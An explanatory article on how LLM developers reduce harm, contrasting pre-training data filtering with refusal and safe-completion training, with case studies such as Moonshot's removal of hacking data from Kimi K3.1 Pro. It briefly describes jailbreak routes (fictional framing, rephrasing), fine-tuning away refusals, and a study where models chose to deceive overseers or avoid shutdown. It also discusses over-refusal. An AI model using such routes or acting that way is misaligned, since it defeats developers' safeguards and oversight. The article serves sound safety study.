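# Post-training safety mitigations in large language models, and how they differ from pre-training data filtering

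## How a language model is trained and where safety measures enter

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models in stages, first on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and then on much smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should answer.

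Some of the web text is material that developers don't want an assistant to repeat, such as instructions for making weapons. Developers deal with it in two main ways, and many use both. Data filtering removes documents containing this material before the model learns from them. Post-training mitigations change the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) after the model has learned from its corpus, most often so that the model refuses certain requests.

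### The training stages

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The next-token loss measures how badly it does:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 1% adds 4.6. After each batch of text, an optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

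The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a recent training run in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team's largest model took 450,000 training steps, each on about 34 million tokens. Near the end of the first phase, the loss averaged 0.88. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 41%. The loss was higher at the end of the second phase, at 0.98, but this doesn't mean the model got worse, because the team had changed the mix of data and some text is harder to predict.

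The pre-training loss does not depend on whether a text is dangerous. To lower the loss on chemistry papers, the model has to encode some chemistry in its weights, and it learns from a poisoner's manual in the same way. Filtering can work because a document left out of the corpus has no effect on the weights.

Few developers publish their training corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Other models use more tokens. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025), and *CypherTurn* (2026), a benchmark paper, lists 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5.

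When safety researchers call a corpus unfiltered, they mean that nobody has screened it specifically for dangerous knowledge. It may still have been heavily filtered for other reasons. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept fewer than 4% after removing spam, adult sites, non-English pages, junk and duplicates.

Mid-training uses the same loss as pre-training but different data. The developer picks better documents and longer ones, and adds worked problems in mathematics and code. Much of this material already resembles the work of an assistant. The K2 team adds transcripts of AI agents using tools, in chat format, and Ettinger and colleagues include instructions and written-out reasoning. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing in data in the next stage's format before pre-training ends.

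The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. This makes a base model awkward to use, even for people trying to get something harmful out of it. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before its release, and they struggled to elicit the behaviours of interest from the base model, so OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) compares two fine-tuned versions instead.

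Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The loss is again next-token loss, usually computed only over the response. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled as better, and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training reinforces those that scored well. The order of these stages varies. The K2 team first used reinforcement learning to train five specialist copies of its largest model in parallel, then merged their weights and finished with SFT.

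| Stage | What the data looks like | Olmo 3 Instruct | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web pages, papers, code | up to 5.93 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected and longer documents, worked problems, some chat and agent transcripts | 150–200 billion tokens | about 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with a desired response | 2.15 million prompts | 330 billion tokens |
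| Preference training | Two responses to a prompt, one marked better | about 260,000 pairs | none listed |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, with a way to score the attempts | chat, mathematics and code | five domains, among them search and tool use |

Post-training uses far less data than the earlier stages. For SmolLM3, a small open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion of mid-training and 37.5 billion of post-training, so post-training is about a third of one percent of the total. K2-Horizon's share is nearer 2%. Post-training also uses a small share of compute. Ettinger and colleagues attribute over 90% of total compute to the base model, though post-training took 9 of the 56 days because they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

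Safety examples make up a small share of post-training data. In the Olmo 3 Instruct data, about 110,000 of the SFT prompts (5%) and 27,000 of the preference pairs (10%) come from safety datasets. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which reuses these preference pairs, describes them as training the model to clearly refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, while still answering safe questions that merely contain sensitive words. Later stages can weaken what earlier ones taught. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 on the Olmo team's safety tests after SFT, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. The score dropped slightly even though the preference data had a larger share of safety examples than the SFT data.

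### Where a developer can intervene

The developer then deploys the model, and its weights normally stay fixed until the next release. Developers can apply safety measures to the training corpus, to the weights after pre-training, and to the system around the model.

In an undated explainer on its technology, OpenAI describes filtering personal information out of the training data and then post-training its models to reject requests for private information. Developers can also remove personal details without deleting whole documents. A.X K2's developers, for example, replace e-mail addresses and phone numbers with placeholder tokens and keep the rest of the text.

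The system is everything that runs when the model is used. OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers to look for violations of its usage policies by GPT-4 users, and it could warn users or suspend or ban their accounts. Such a classifier is a system-level guardrail, which can block an answer the model would otherwise give without changing the model's weights.

### One question, four models

Suppose a user asks how to make a compound that is both a routine industrial intermediate and a poison. This is a dual-use question, meaning that the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. Four versions of one model receive it. Two were pre-trained on the full corpus and two on a corpus without the documents on this kind of chemistry. One of each pair has also gone through safety training. The answers described next are predictions based on how each version was trained.

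A base model trained on unfiltered data continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt looks like an exam paper, it probably writes more exam questions, and if it looks like the opening of a reference article, it probably writes the rest, with as much correct detail as it learned from its training data. The model has not been trained to refuse, so the main obstacles for a malicious user are its errors and the effort of phrasing the prompt well.

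After safety training, the same model probably refuses or gives a safe completion, which helps as far as safety rules allow. A safe completion explains what the compound is for, why it is dangerous and how the law controls it, but leaves out the procedure. This training does little to remove the chemistry from the weights. It makes refusals and safe completions much more probable after prompts like this one, so a user who finds an unusual enough prompt (a "jailbreak") may still get the procedure.

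The filtered base model does not refuse either. It writes fluently in the style of a chemistry text, but the critical steps are likely to be vague or wrong. Their accuracy depends on what the filter missed and on how much the model can work out from the ordinary chemistry that the developer left in the training data.

The filtered model with safety training probably refuses, and a user would have trouble telling its refusal from the unfiltered model's. If the refusal fails, the unfiltered model can give a usable answer, while the filtered model gives roughly what the filtered base model would have written. The two may not refuse equally reliably, since the filtered model has learned less about what makes the request dangerous.

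Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *Alignment Pretraining* to study the effect of text about AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without such text, and tested each model before and after identical SFT and preference training. A blocklist flagged about 9% of the pre-training documents. In the test, the model played an AI assistant and chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding shutdown. The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Post-training lowered the rates of the worst models, but differences between the models persisted.

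Choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model had almost no preference, and the filter shifted it moderately. The experiment shows that the effect of a change to the corpus can still be visible after post-training. It provides little evidence on the chemistry question, because the filter removed descriptions of how AIs behave and the test measured which behaviour the model chose, not whether it lacked a procedure it had never read.

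### Hosted and open-weight models

The differences between these four models matter more or less depending on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, users send prompts to the developer's servers and get text back. They can try jailbreaks, but the developer can monitor traffic, put classifiers in front of the model, close accounts and replace the model. Users cannot retrain the model unless the developer sells that as a service.

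An open-weight model is released as a file that people can download. The smallest K2-Horizon model is 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone; the largest is 758 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without guardrails and train it further on their own examples, including examples of compliance with harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the file. Of the three places to intervene, only the corpus and the weights still matter after release, and anyone with the file can change the weights.

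Sometimes users can get a model without refusal training and don't need to retrain it themselves. The K2 team released 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) covering every training stage, and the Allen Institute also published its base models, so anyone can download these models as they stood before post-training. Any protection in these versions has to come from the pre-training corpus. This risk has to be weighed against the value of open releases to researchers, including those who study safety training.

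The same model can also be offered both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to release the full weights by July 27, 2026. A safety case that relied on monitoring would have held at launch, but it would no longer have applied to anyone who downloaded the weights and ran their own copy.

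### How the two-part division took shape

The GPT-4 system card reports that OpenAI combined "dataset interventions and interventions after pre-training" to reduce harm at the level of the model. It lists monitoring and content classifiers separately under system safety, the third place to intervene.

The only target OpenAI named for pre-training filtering was inappropriate erotic text, which it found with classifiers and a word list and removed from the data. All the other mitigations came in post-training. Human trainers wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked outputs, and the rankings supplied a reward for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 itself supplied another reward by grading responses against written rules, such as whether a refusal had the desired style. OpenAI had used the same basic method of demonstrations and rankings in 2022 to make GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-4 would have refused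 a chemistry question like the one above because it was trained to, and the card mentions no attempt to keep the chemistry out of the pre-training data.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but called its models "still quite brittle" after post-training. The figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much pre-training data filtering or post-training contributed. However, filtering erotica out of the pre-training data is very unlikely to explain why a model declines to help plan a crime.

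Separating the contributions requires pre-training the same model at least twice, once on each corpus, and then giving both versions the same post-training. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. That would cost about $40,000 per model at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for Olmo 3, and these models are far smaller than the ones people use every day.

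## Where post-training mitigation ends and data filtering begins

In the chemistry example the two methods were easy to tell apart, because one developer deleted documents before training and the other trained a finished model to refuse. Many real measures are harder to classify. A developer can delete data long after pre-training or write refusals into the pre-training corpus, and "filtering" can mean either deleting training documents or blocking a chatbot's answers. Three tests help: when the developer applies the measure, what the measure does, and what the developer wants to change.

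### The three tests

Timing is the easiest to check: the measure comes either before the model has learned from its corpus or after.

The operation is whether the measure withholds data or trains a response. Training lowers a loss summed over examples. Filtering takes examples out of the sum:

$$\sum_{x \in D}\ell(\theta; x)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_{x \in D\setminus F}\ell(\theta; x)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $F$ is the part the developer removes, and $\ell(\theta; x)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on example $x$. Response training adds a new sum, over a set $R$ of prompts $p$ and desired responses $r$:

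$$\sum_{(p,r)\in R}\ell(\theta; r \mid p)$$

This is the loss for SFT. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other losses, but like SFT, they add something for the model to learn from, which a filter never does.

A safety measure is meant to change either a model's knowledge or its behaviour. Knowledge includes skills, such as writing a working cyberattack. Behaviour is what the model does with its knowledge, including whether it refuses. The aim determines how to test the measure. Evaluators can check for a change in behaviour by counting refusals, but to check for a change in knowledge they need a model that doesn't refuse and a test of whether its answers are right.

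In clear cases, an intervention's timing, method and target all lead to the same classification. Removing chemistry documents from the pre-training corpus counts as data filtering because it happens early, withholds data and targets knowledge, while refusal training counts as post-training mitigation because it happens late, trains a response and targets behaviour.

A measure's timing, operation and aim can suggest different classifications. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI systems from a pre-training corpus to change which actions the model chose. The timing and operation were those of a filter, but the aim was behavioural. It would be strange to call this anything but data filtering, so the aim can't settle how to classify a measure. Timing is a weak guide too, since mid-training data already looks a lot like post-training data.

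When the tests disagree, the best name describes the operation and includes the stage, as in "mid-training data filtering". The stage matters because a filter can stop a model from learning something at that stage but doesn't remove what the model learned earlier.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI released a successor to Kimi K3 that is hard to classify. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 post-trained with much more compute and with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once.

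The extra training also made the model better at hacking, which nobody had intended. According to Moonshot's explanation, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the skill came partly from security material in the general mid-training data and partly from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

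This is filtering when classified by operation, because Moonshot removed material from two stages and neither removal trains the model to decline anything. Removing a reinforcement learning task is still filtering, though it differs slightly from removing a document. The model mostly loses practice on attacks, where some attempts would have earned a reward and become more likely.

Timing gives a mixed answer, because the removal happens both before and after the point where the base model is complete. It's also slightly odd for a post-trained version of K3 to have new mid-training data. Either Moonshot went back to K3's pre-trained weights and repeated mid-training, or it trained the finished K3 on more data of this kind. In both cases the main pre-training run was over, and the removal could not undo what the model had learned from that run.

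The news coverage makes it easy to miss the distinction between pre-training and post-training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the "training corpus", which many readers will take to mean the pre-training corpus.

Moonshot wanted to limit what the model can do. According to AsiaOne, the company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The most accurate name for its method is therefore filtering of mid-training and reinforcement learning data. The terms "pre-training data filtering" and "refusal training" would be misleading because the model had already seen the material and was not being taught to refuse requests.

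### What Moonshot's comparison shows

Unlike most developers, Moonshot also trained a second build with the same recipe but without the removal. It tested both builds on xdev-bench-hard, an in-house test of writing exploits. An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what the attacker wants.

*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the test's tasks, which reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to run code of its own choosing in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It gets up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length.

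The build without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

The two builds share a recipe, so the 9.5-point gap between them is good evidence that filtering weakened the model. The effect looks small beside the 57-point rise from K3 to the unfiltered build, since the filtered build lost only about a sixth of that gain. It looks larger in the share of unsolved tasks, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

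The scoring rule may also hide part of the effect, since a task counts as solved if any of the three attempts works. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with success rate $p$ per attempt would solve a share $1-(1-p)^3$ of the tasks. Scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would then mean per-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a gap of 12 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only rough estimates.

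Antipov points out that an 81% score doesn't mean the model can break into eight of ten programs. Moonshot chose the tasks, and the model received a hint and the vulnerable code. Because of the hint, the test mostly measures exploit writing. If the removal did more damage to the model's ability to find flaws unaided, this test would probably miss it.

There was only one filtered build, so the effects of losing the reinforcement learning practice and losing the documents can't be separated. Either could explain nearly all of the gap. Moonshot would have needed two more builds, each with only one of the removals, which is expensive for a model this large. The comparison also didn't include a version of the model whose pre-training corpus lacked security material. The 9.5 points therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of what pre-training data filtering could do, which could have a much larger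 effect.

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that tries and fails. This could matter if one build refused more often, but there is little reason to expect that from two builds with the same recipe. Tamper resistance is a bigger gap in the evidence. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for someone with the weights to restore what Moonshot removed.

Outside tests confirm that the released model, K3.1 Pro, is much better at hacking than K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, scores rose from K3's 58% to 95% on the security test CyberGym-E2E-AA, and from 41% to 64% on the firm's Cyber Index. The rest of the new training therefore added far more hacking ability than the removal took away, but the removal's own effect can't be determined from these figures because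 the firm's comparison has no unfiltered build.

Antipov reports that Moonshot attributes this to better programming, better bug-finding and longer chains of actions, which all make a model better at security tasks even if nobody trains it to hack. Artificial Analysis's results fit this account. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 13% to 67% over the same period. The account is also plausible because finding a memory error takes many of the same skills whether a programmer wants to fix it or an attacker wants to exploit it. Moonshot wanted its model to be able to fix such errors, so it had to leave in much of the data that also supports exploiting them.

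It is less clear whether the removal met Moonshot's own goal. Constantin reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the in-house test. The unfiltered build would have beaten that score, but the released one did not. On the Cyber Index, however, Franzen reports that the released K3.1 Pro beat a version of the same DeepSeek model, 64% to 57%. Whether K3.1 Pro pushed open models forward therefore depends on the test. Moonshot's stated limit was looser, since it concerned the frontier for all models, not just open ones. Maier reports the company's position that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

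### Four more cases

Developers can write refusals into the pre-training corpus, as researchers did in the Safety Pretraining project. This happens at the same stage as data filtering, but like refusal training, it adds examples of responses for the model to imitate. It is response training at an unusually early stage, not data filtering or post-training mitigation. The early stage could matter for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a base model to avoid refusal training may find that it already refuses.

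Unlearning shares filtering's aim of producing a model that lacks certain knowledge, but it starts from a model that already has that knowledge. One simple method trains the model on the unwanted documents again, this time raising the next-token loss on them instead of lowering it. Unlearning is a post-training mitigation because it changes a pre-trained model's weights through further training. Unlike a filtered model, an unlearned model has already learned from the unwanted documents, and traces of that knowledge may remain.

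Cleaning a fine-tuning set is data filtering, though it happens in post-training. Suppose a developer has 100 example answers to dangerous requests, of which 60 comply and 40 refuse. Deleting the 60 withholds data, but it also leaves a set that teaches the model only to refuse. The operation test separates filtering from mitigation less cleanly than the formulas suggest, because removing some examples gives the others more influence. Still, the deletion adds no examples, and deleting all 100 would leave no refusal training. Cleaning at this stage does not remove dangerous knowledge that the base model already has.

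System-level guardrails are neither data filtering nor post-training mitigations, since they don't change the training data or the weights. A guardrail that blocks answers is often called an output filter, and this name is probably the most common source of confusion. The same classifier can be used in all three ways. Running it on the corpus and deleting what it flags is data filtering, using its scores as a reward in reinforcement learning is a post-training mitigation, and using it to block answers before they reach users is a guardrail.

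| Measure | When | What it does | Aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing chemistry documents from the corpus | Pre-training | Withholds data | Knowledge | Data filtering |
| Removing text about AI systems from the corpus | Pre-training | Withholds data | Behaviour | Data filtering |
| Refusal training | Post-training | Trains a response | Behaviour | Post-training mitigation |
| Removing security data and tasks (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Withholds data | Knowledge, mainly skill | Data filtering at later stages |
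| Writing refusals into the corpus | Pre-training | Trains a response | Behaviour | Neither: early response training |
| Unlearning | Post-training | Trains new outputs on the target domain | Knowledge | Post-training mitigation |
| Cleaning a fine-tuning set | Post-training | Withholds data | Usually behaviour | Data filtering of fine-tuning data |
| System-level guardrail | During use | Blocks or flags text | Behaviour of the whole system | Neither |

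### How official texts divide the measures

Regulators in the European Union and China also sort these measures mainly by what they do. The training stage matters less to them.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers whose models are advanced enough to carry what EU law calls systemic risk. The chapter gives eight examples of safety mitigations, with separate entries for filtering training data, monitoring and filtering a model's inputs or outputs, and fine-tuning a model to refuse. Providers don't have to use every one, but those they choose must be robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model.

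The entry on data does not distinguish pre-training data from later data, so Moonshot's removal would fit there. The entry's only example is removing "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written-out reasoning that doesn't match how a model reached its answer, because they may give the model bad propensities. The filtering in this example is meant to change the model's behaviour, not to remove dangerous knowledge.

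Elsewhere the chapter does separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Providers who sort models into risk tiers must define the tiers by capabilities and may also use propensities. On a plain reading, a removal like Moonshot's could move a model into a lower tier if it weakened the model enough. If a provider defines its tiers by capabilities alone, refusal training would not lower a model's tier, but it could still help the provider argue that the risk is acceptable.

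The chapter also has a rule for outside testing, which works better for refusal training than for filtering. Providers must let independent evaluators use the version of a model with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. The chapter's example is a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A developer can make such a version from the same base model, but showing what a pre-training filter did would require pre-training a second model on unfiltered data, and few would pay for that. Moonshot's unfiltered build provides the equivalent comparison for its later-stage removal.

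China's rules are more quantitative. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China as GB/T 45654-2025, sets requirements for generative AI services, mainly those that can shape public opinion. It took effect on November 1, 2025. Its separate chapters on training data, the model, and measures around the service closely match the three places where a developer can intervene.

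The main limit on training data applies to each source, such as a website or a dataset. The provider checks a sample before and after collecting from the source, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". This phrase covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. Most are types of content the authorities don't want a service to produce, and the list has no separate entry for knowledge of weapons or hacking.

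The provider must then filter all training data, including data from sources that passed. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand and at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers. At least 96% of the items checked by hand, and 98% of the data checked automatically, must be free of prohibited content. The standard defines training data to include data for later training stages, so the same filtering rule applies to fine-tuning sets.

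For the model, at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 kinds of risk: the same 29, plus inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a provider presumably can't reach 90% by adding a guardrail to a bad model. The standard suggests methods such as fine-tuning on safety examples. It also mentions unlearning as a way to deal with backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), under its rules for the model rather than those for data.

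The standard requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. To test this, providers need at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A cautious provider might otherwise train a model to refuse all questions on these subjects, so the standard also treats over-refusal as a failure.

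The standard covers guardrails in its chapter on the service. Providers must check user input with keywords, classifiers or similar means, and must suspend service to people who keep entering prohibited content. According to an appendix, providers generally use classifiers both to filter training data and to assess the safety of a model's output.

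## Refusal training

The Chinese test has 500 questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model must learn to distinguish the two. Examples of refusals can't teach this on their own, because a model trained only on them could do well by declining everything. Refusal training therefore pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with answers. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most of the difficulty is in choosing the examples.

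### From a policy to a training set

Refusal training starts with a written policy that divides sensitive requests into categories, such as weapons, privacy and sexual content, and sets out what the model may do in each. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older policy on crime, under which the decision to refuse depended on the prompt. If a user sought anything close to "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, the model had to refuse. This rule is simple to apply, but it also makes the model refuse a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for them.

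The developer then collects prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. For borderline prompts, whether a response is acceptable depends on how much detail it gives. Prompts can come from real conversations, from people paid to attack the model, or from other models. Most chatbots decline to write harmful prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with few restrictions, to write the thousands they needed as raw material for a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks. Half of the jailbreaks in its fixed test sets come from an attacker that supplied no training data, because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fail on new ones.

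Each prompt also needs a response. People can write these, as OpenAI's trainers did for GPT-4, but for its reasoning models OpenAI generates them with a method called deliberative alignment. The developer adds the relevant policy to the prompt and tells a model to consult it before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, which can also read the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the user's original words, the reasoning and the answer. After enough examples, the model can apply the policy even when it isn't in the prompt. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new responses instead of hiring writers again, though any mistake the second model makes consistently will end up in the training set.

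Fine-tuning mixes these examples with a much larger set of ordinary ones, and the loss is the same for both kinds:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p,r)\in R}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid p, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Here $R$ is the set of prompts $p$ and responses $r$, $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a response, $|r|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $N$ is the total number of response tokens in $R$. A reasoning model's response includes its written-out reasoning.

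The formula has no term for safety, so the model learns to refuse the same way it learns to write a recipe. Suppose a base model gives the word "Sorry" a 2% probability after a dangerous prompt. That token adds 3.9 to the sum, but only 0.02 if training raises its probability to 98%. The later words of a stock refusal are easy to predict after the first few, so a model trained on short refusals mostly learns when to start one.

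### Learning intent or learning words

Developers want the model to recognise harmful intent, but the model may learn to react to certain words instead. Suppose every training prompt that contains the word "kill" asks for help with violence and is paired with a refusal. The model can reach the same low loss on these prompts by recognising violent intent or by refusing whenever the word appears, so training on them does not favour recognising intent.

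The developer breaks the tie by adding 100 harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", and pairing them with helpful answers. A model that relies only on the word "kill" can now do no better than give refusal a 50% probability on all 200 prompts, which produces a loss of 0.69 per prompt on the choice between refusing and answering. A model that recognises intent still has almost no loss, so training favours it.

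When refusal training leaves out safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, models can learn to refuse those too. Bianchi and colleagues (2023), cited by Cui and colleagues, found that adding safety examples to fine-tuning made models safer but could also make them reject such prompts.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can also teach a model shortcuts. When Cui and colleagues had Mixtral rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones, it repeatedly moved them into fiction, turning a question about stealing a car into one about stealing a car in a movie. It also added words like "safe" and "legal", so they instructed it to avoid both patterns. They were building a test, but the same patterns would probably do more damage in training data. If most of the look-alikes a model is trained to answer mention a movie, it can learn to answer anything that mentions a movie, and putting a harmful request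 in a fictional setting is a familiar kind of jailbreak.

Even a model that has learned to look for intent can judge it only from the prompt, and most prompts don't state it. Yuan and colleagues show this with two requests to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse. Both asked for the same electrical specifications for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused in a single sentence when it began by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

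Yuan and colleagues call the second request slightly more explicitly malicious and blame the result on training that centres on intent. But neither request states a purpose, and a fireworks technician could have sent either. The example is at least as consistent with a model that reacts to wording as with one that infers intent, and a single pair of requests can't show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, a user can get the specifications by rephrasing the question.

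### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described safe-completion training, which it had used for GPT-5. Training built around hard refusals, which decline and offer nothing else, sorts prompts into allowed and disallowed. Safe-completion training instead judges whether the response is safe. The model relies less on guessing who is typing, since a technician and a bomb-maker can receive the same answer as long as it is safe to give to both.

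OpenAI first rewrote the policy on crime. The test is now whether a response would meaningfully facilitate harm, for example through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A user who asks how car thieves work gets a broad overview of well-known methods. Stated intent still matters, so a user who writes that they want to blow up a building gets a polite refusal, even if the information requested is harmless.

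The SFT examples also changed, so the model learns to choose among three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a high level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

The largest change came in reinforcement learning. Under the older method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused. Now each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

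$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that seriously violates the policy has $s = 0$ and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goals, for instance by clearly explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative.

The following scores for the chemistry question from the first section are invented. The full procedure might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of the compound's uses, dangers and legal controls might get $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour the explanation.

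Because the reward is a product, a response can also score higher by being more helpful but somewhat less safe. If adding a little too much detail raised $h$ to 0.9 and lowered $s$ to 0.8, the reward would rise to 0.72. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but this formula achieves that only if small violations lower the safety score sharply enough.

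### How safe completions compare with refusals

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, which resembled OpenAI's o4-mini, only the safety training differed. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so safety training alone can't account for the gap between them.

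The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model labeled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked whether each response broke the policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. A separate set of 620 prompts covered dangerous biology.

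| Measure | Controlled pair, refusal training → safe completion | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | about the same | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts | more than 1 point higher | higher |
| Responses that human reviewers rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
| Share of comparisons in which reviewers found the model more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |
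| Helpfulness of safe responses on biology | about 0.5 points higher | higher |
| Moderate or high harm among unsafe biology responses | lower | 42.7% → 14.7% |

The dual-use result matters most because sorting by intent should fail on these prompts. Safety on them also rose in the controlled pair, which is good evidence that the training method caused at least part of the improvement. Helpfulness on dual-use prompts rose by a small but statistically significant amount in the controlled pair.

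The scoring scale makes the large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts look more impressive than it is. On this four-point scale, a hard refusal scores 1 by definition, a response with some safety education scores 2, and one with useful alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or more by giving more informative refusals, without answering any more of the question.

The helpfulness scores may also miss a drawback of safe completion because they cover only safe responses. o3's full answer to the fireworks question would be excluded if the grader judged it unsafe, yet a licensed technician may well have preferred it to GPT-5's answer, which declined to give any figures and recommended the manufacturer's data sheet. The human comparison is a useful check because reviewers judged every pair, safe or not. They still found the safe-completion model more helpful far more often.

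The reviewers also didn't see OpenAI's policy. The automated safety grader applied that policy, and the reward was based on it too, so a model could in principle have learned to satisfy the policy's wording without becoming safer. The human ratings make that unlikely, because the share of responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair.

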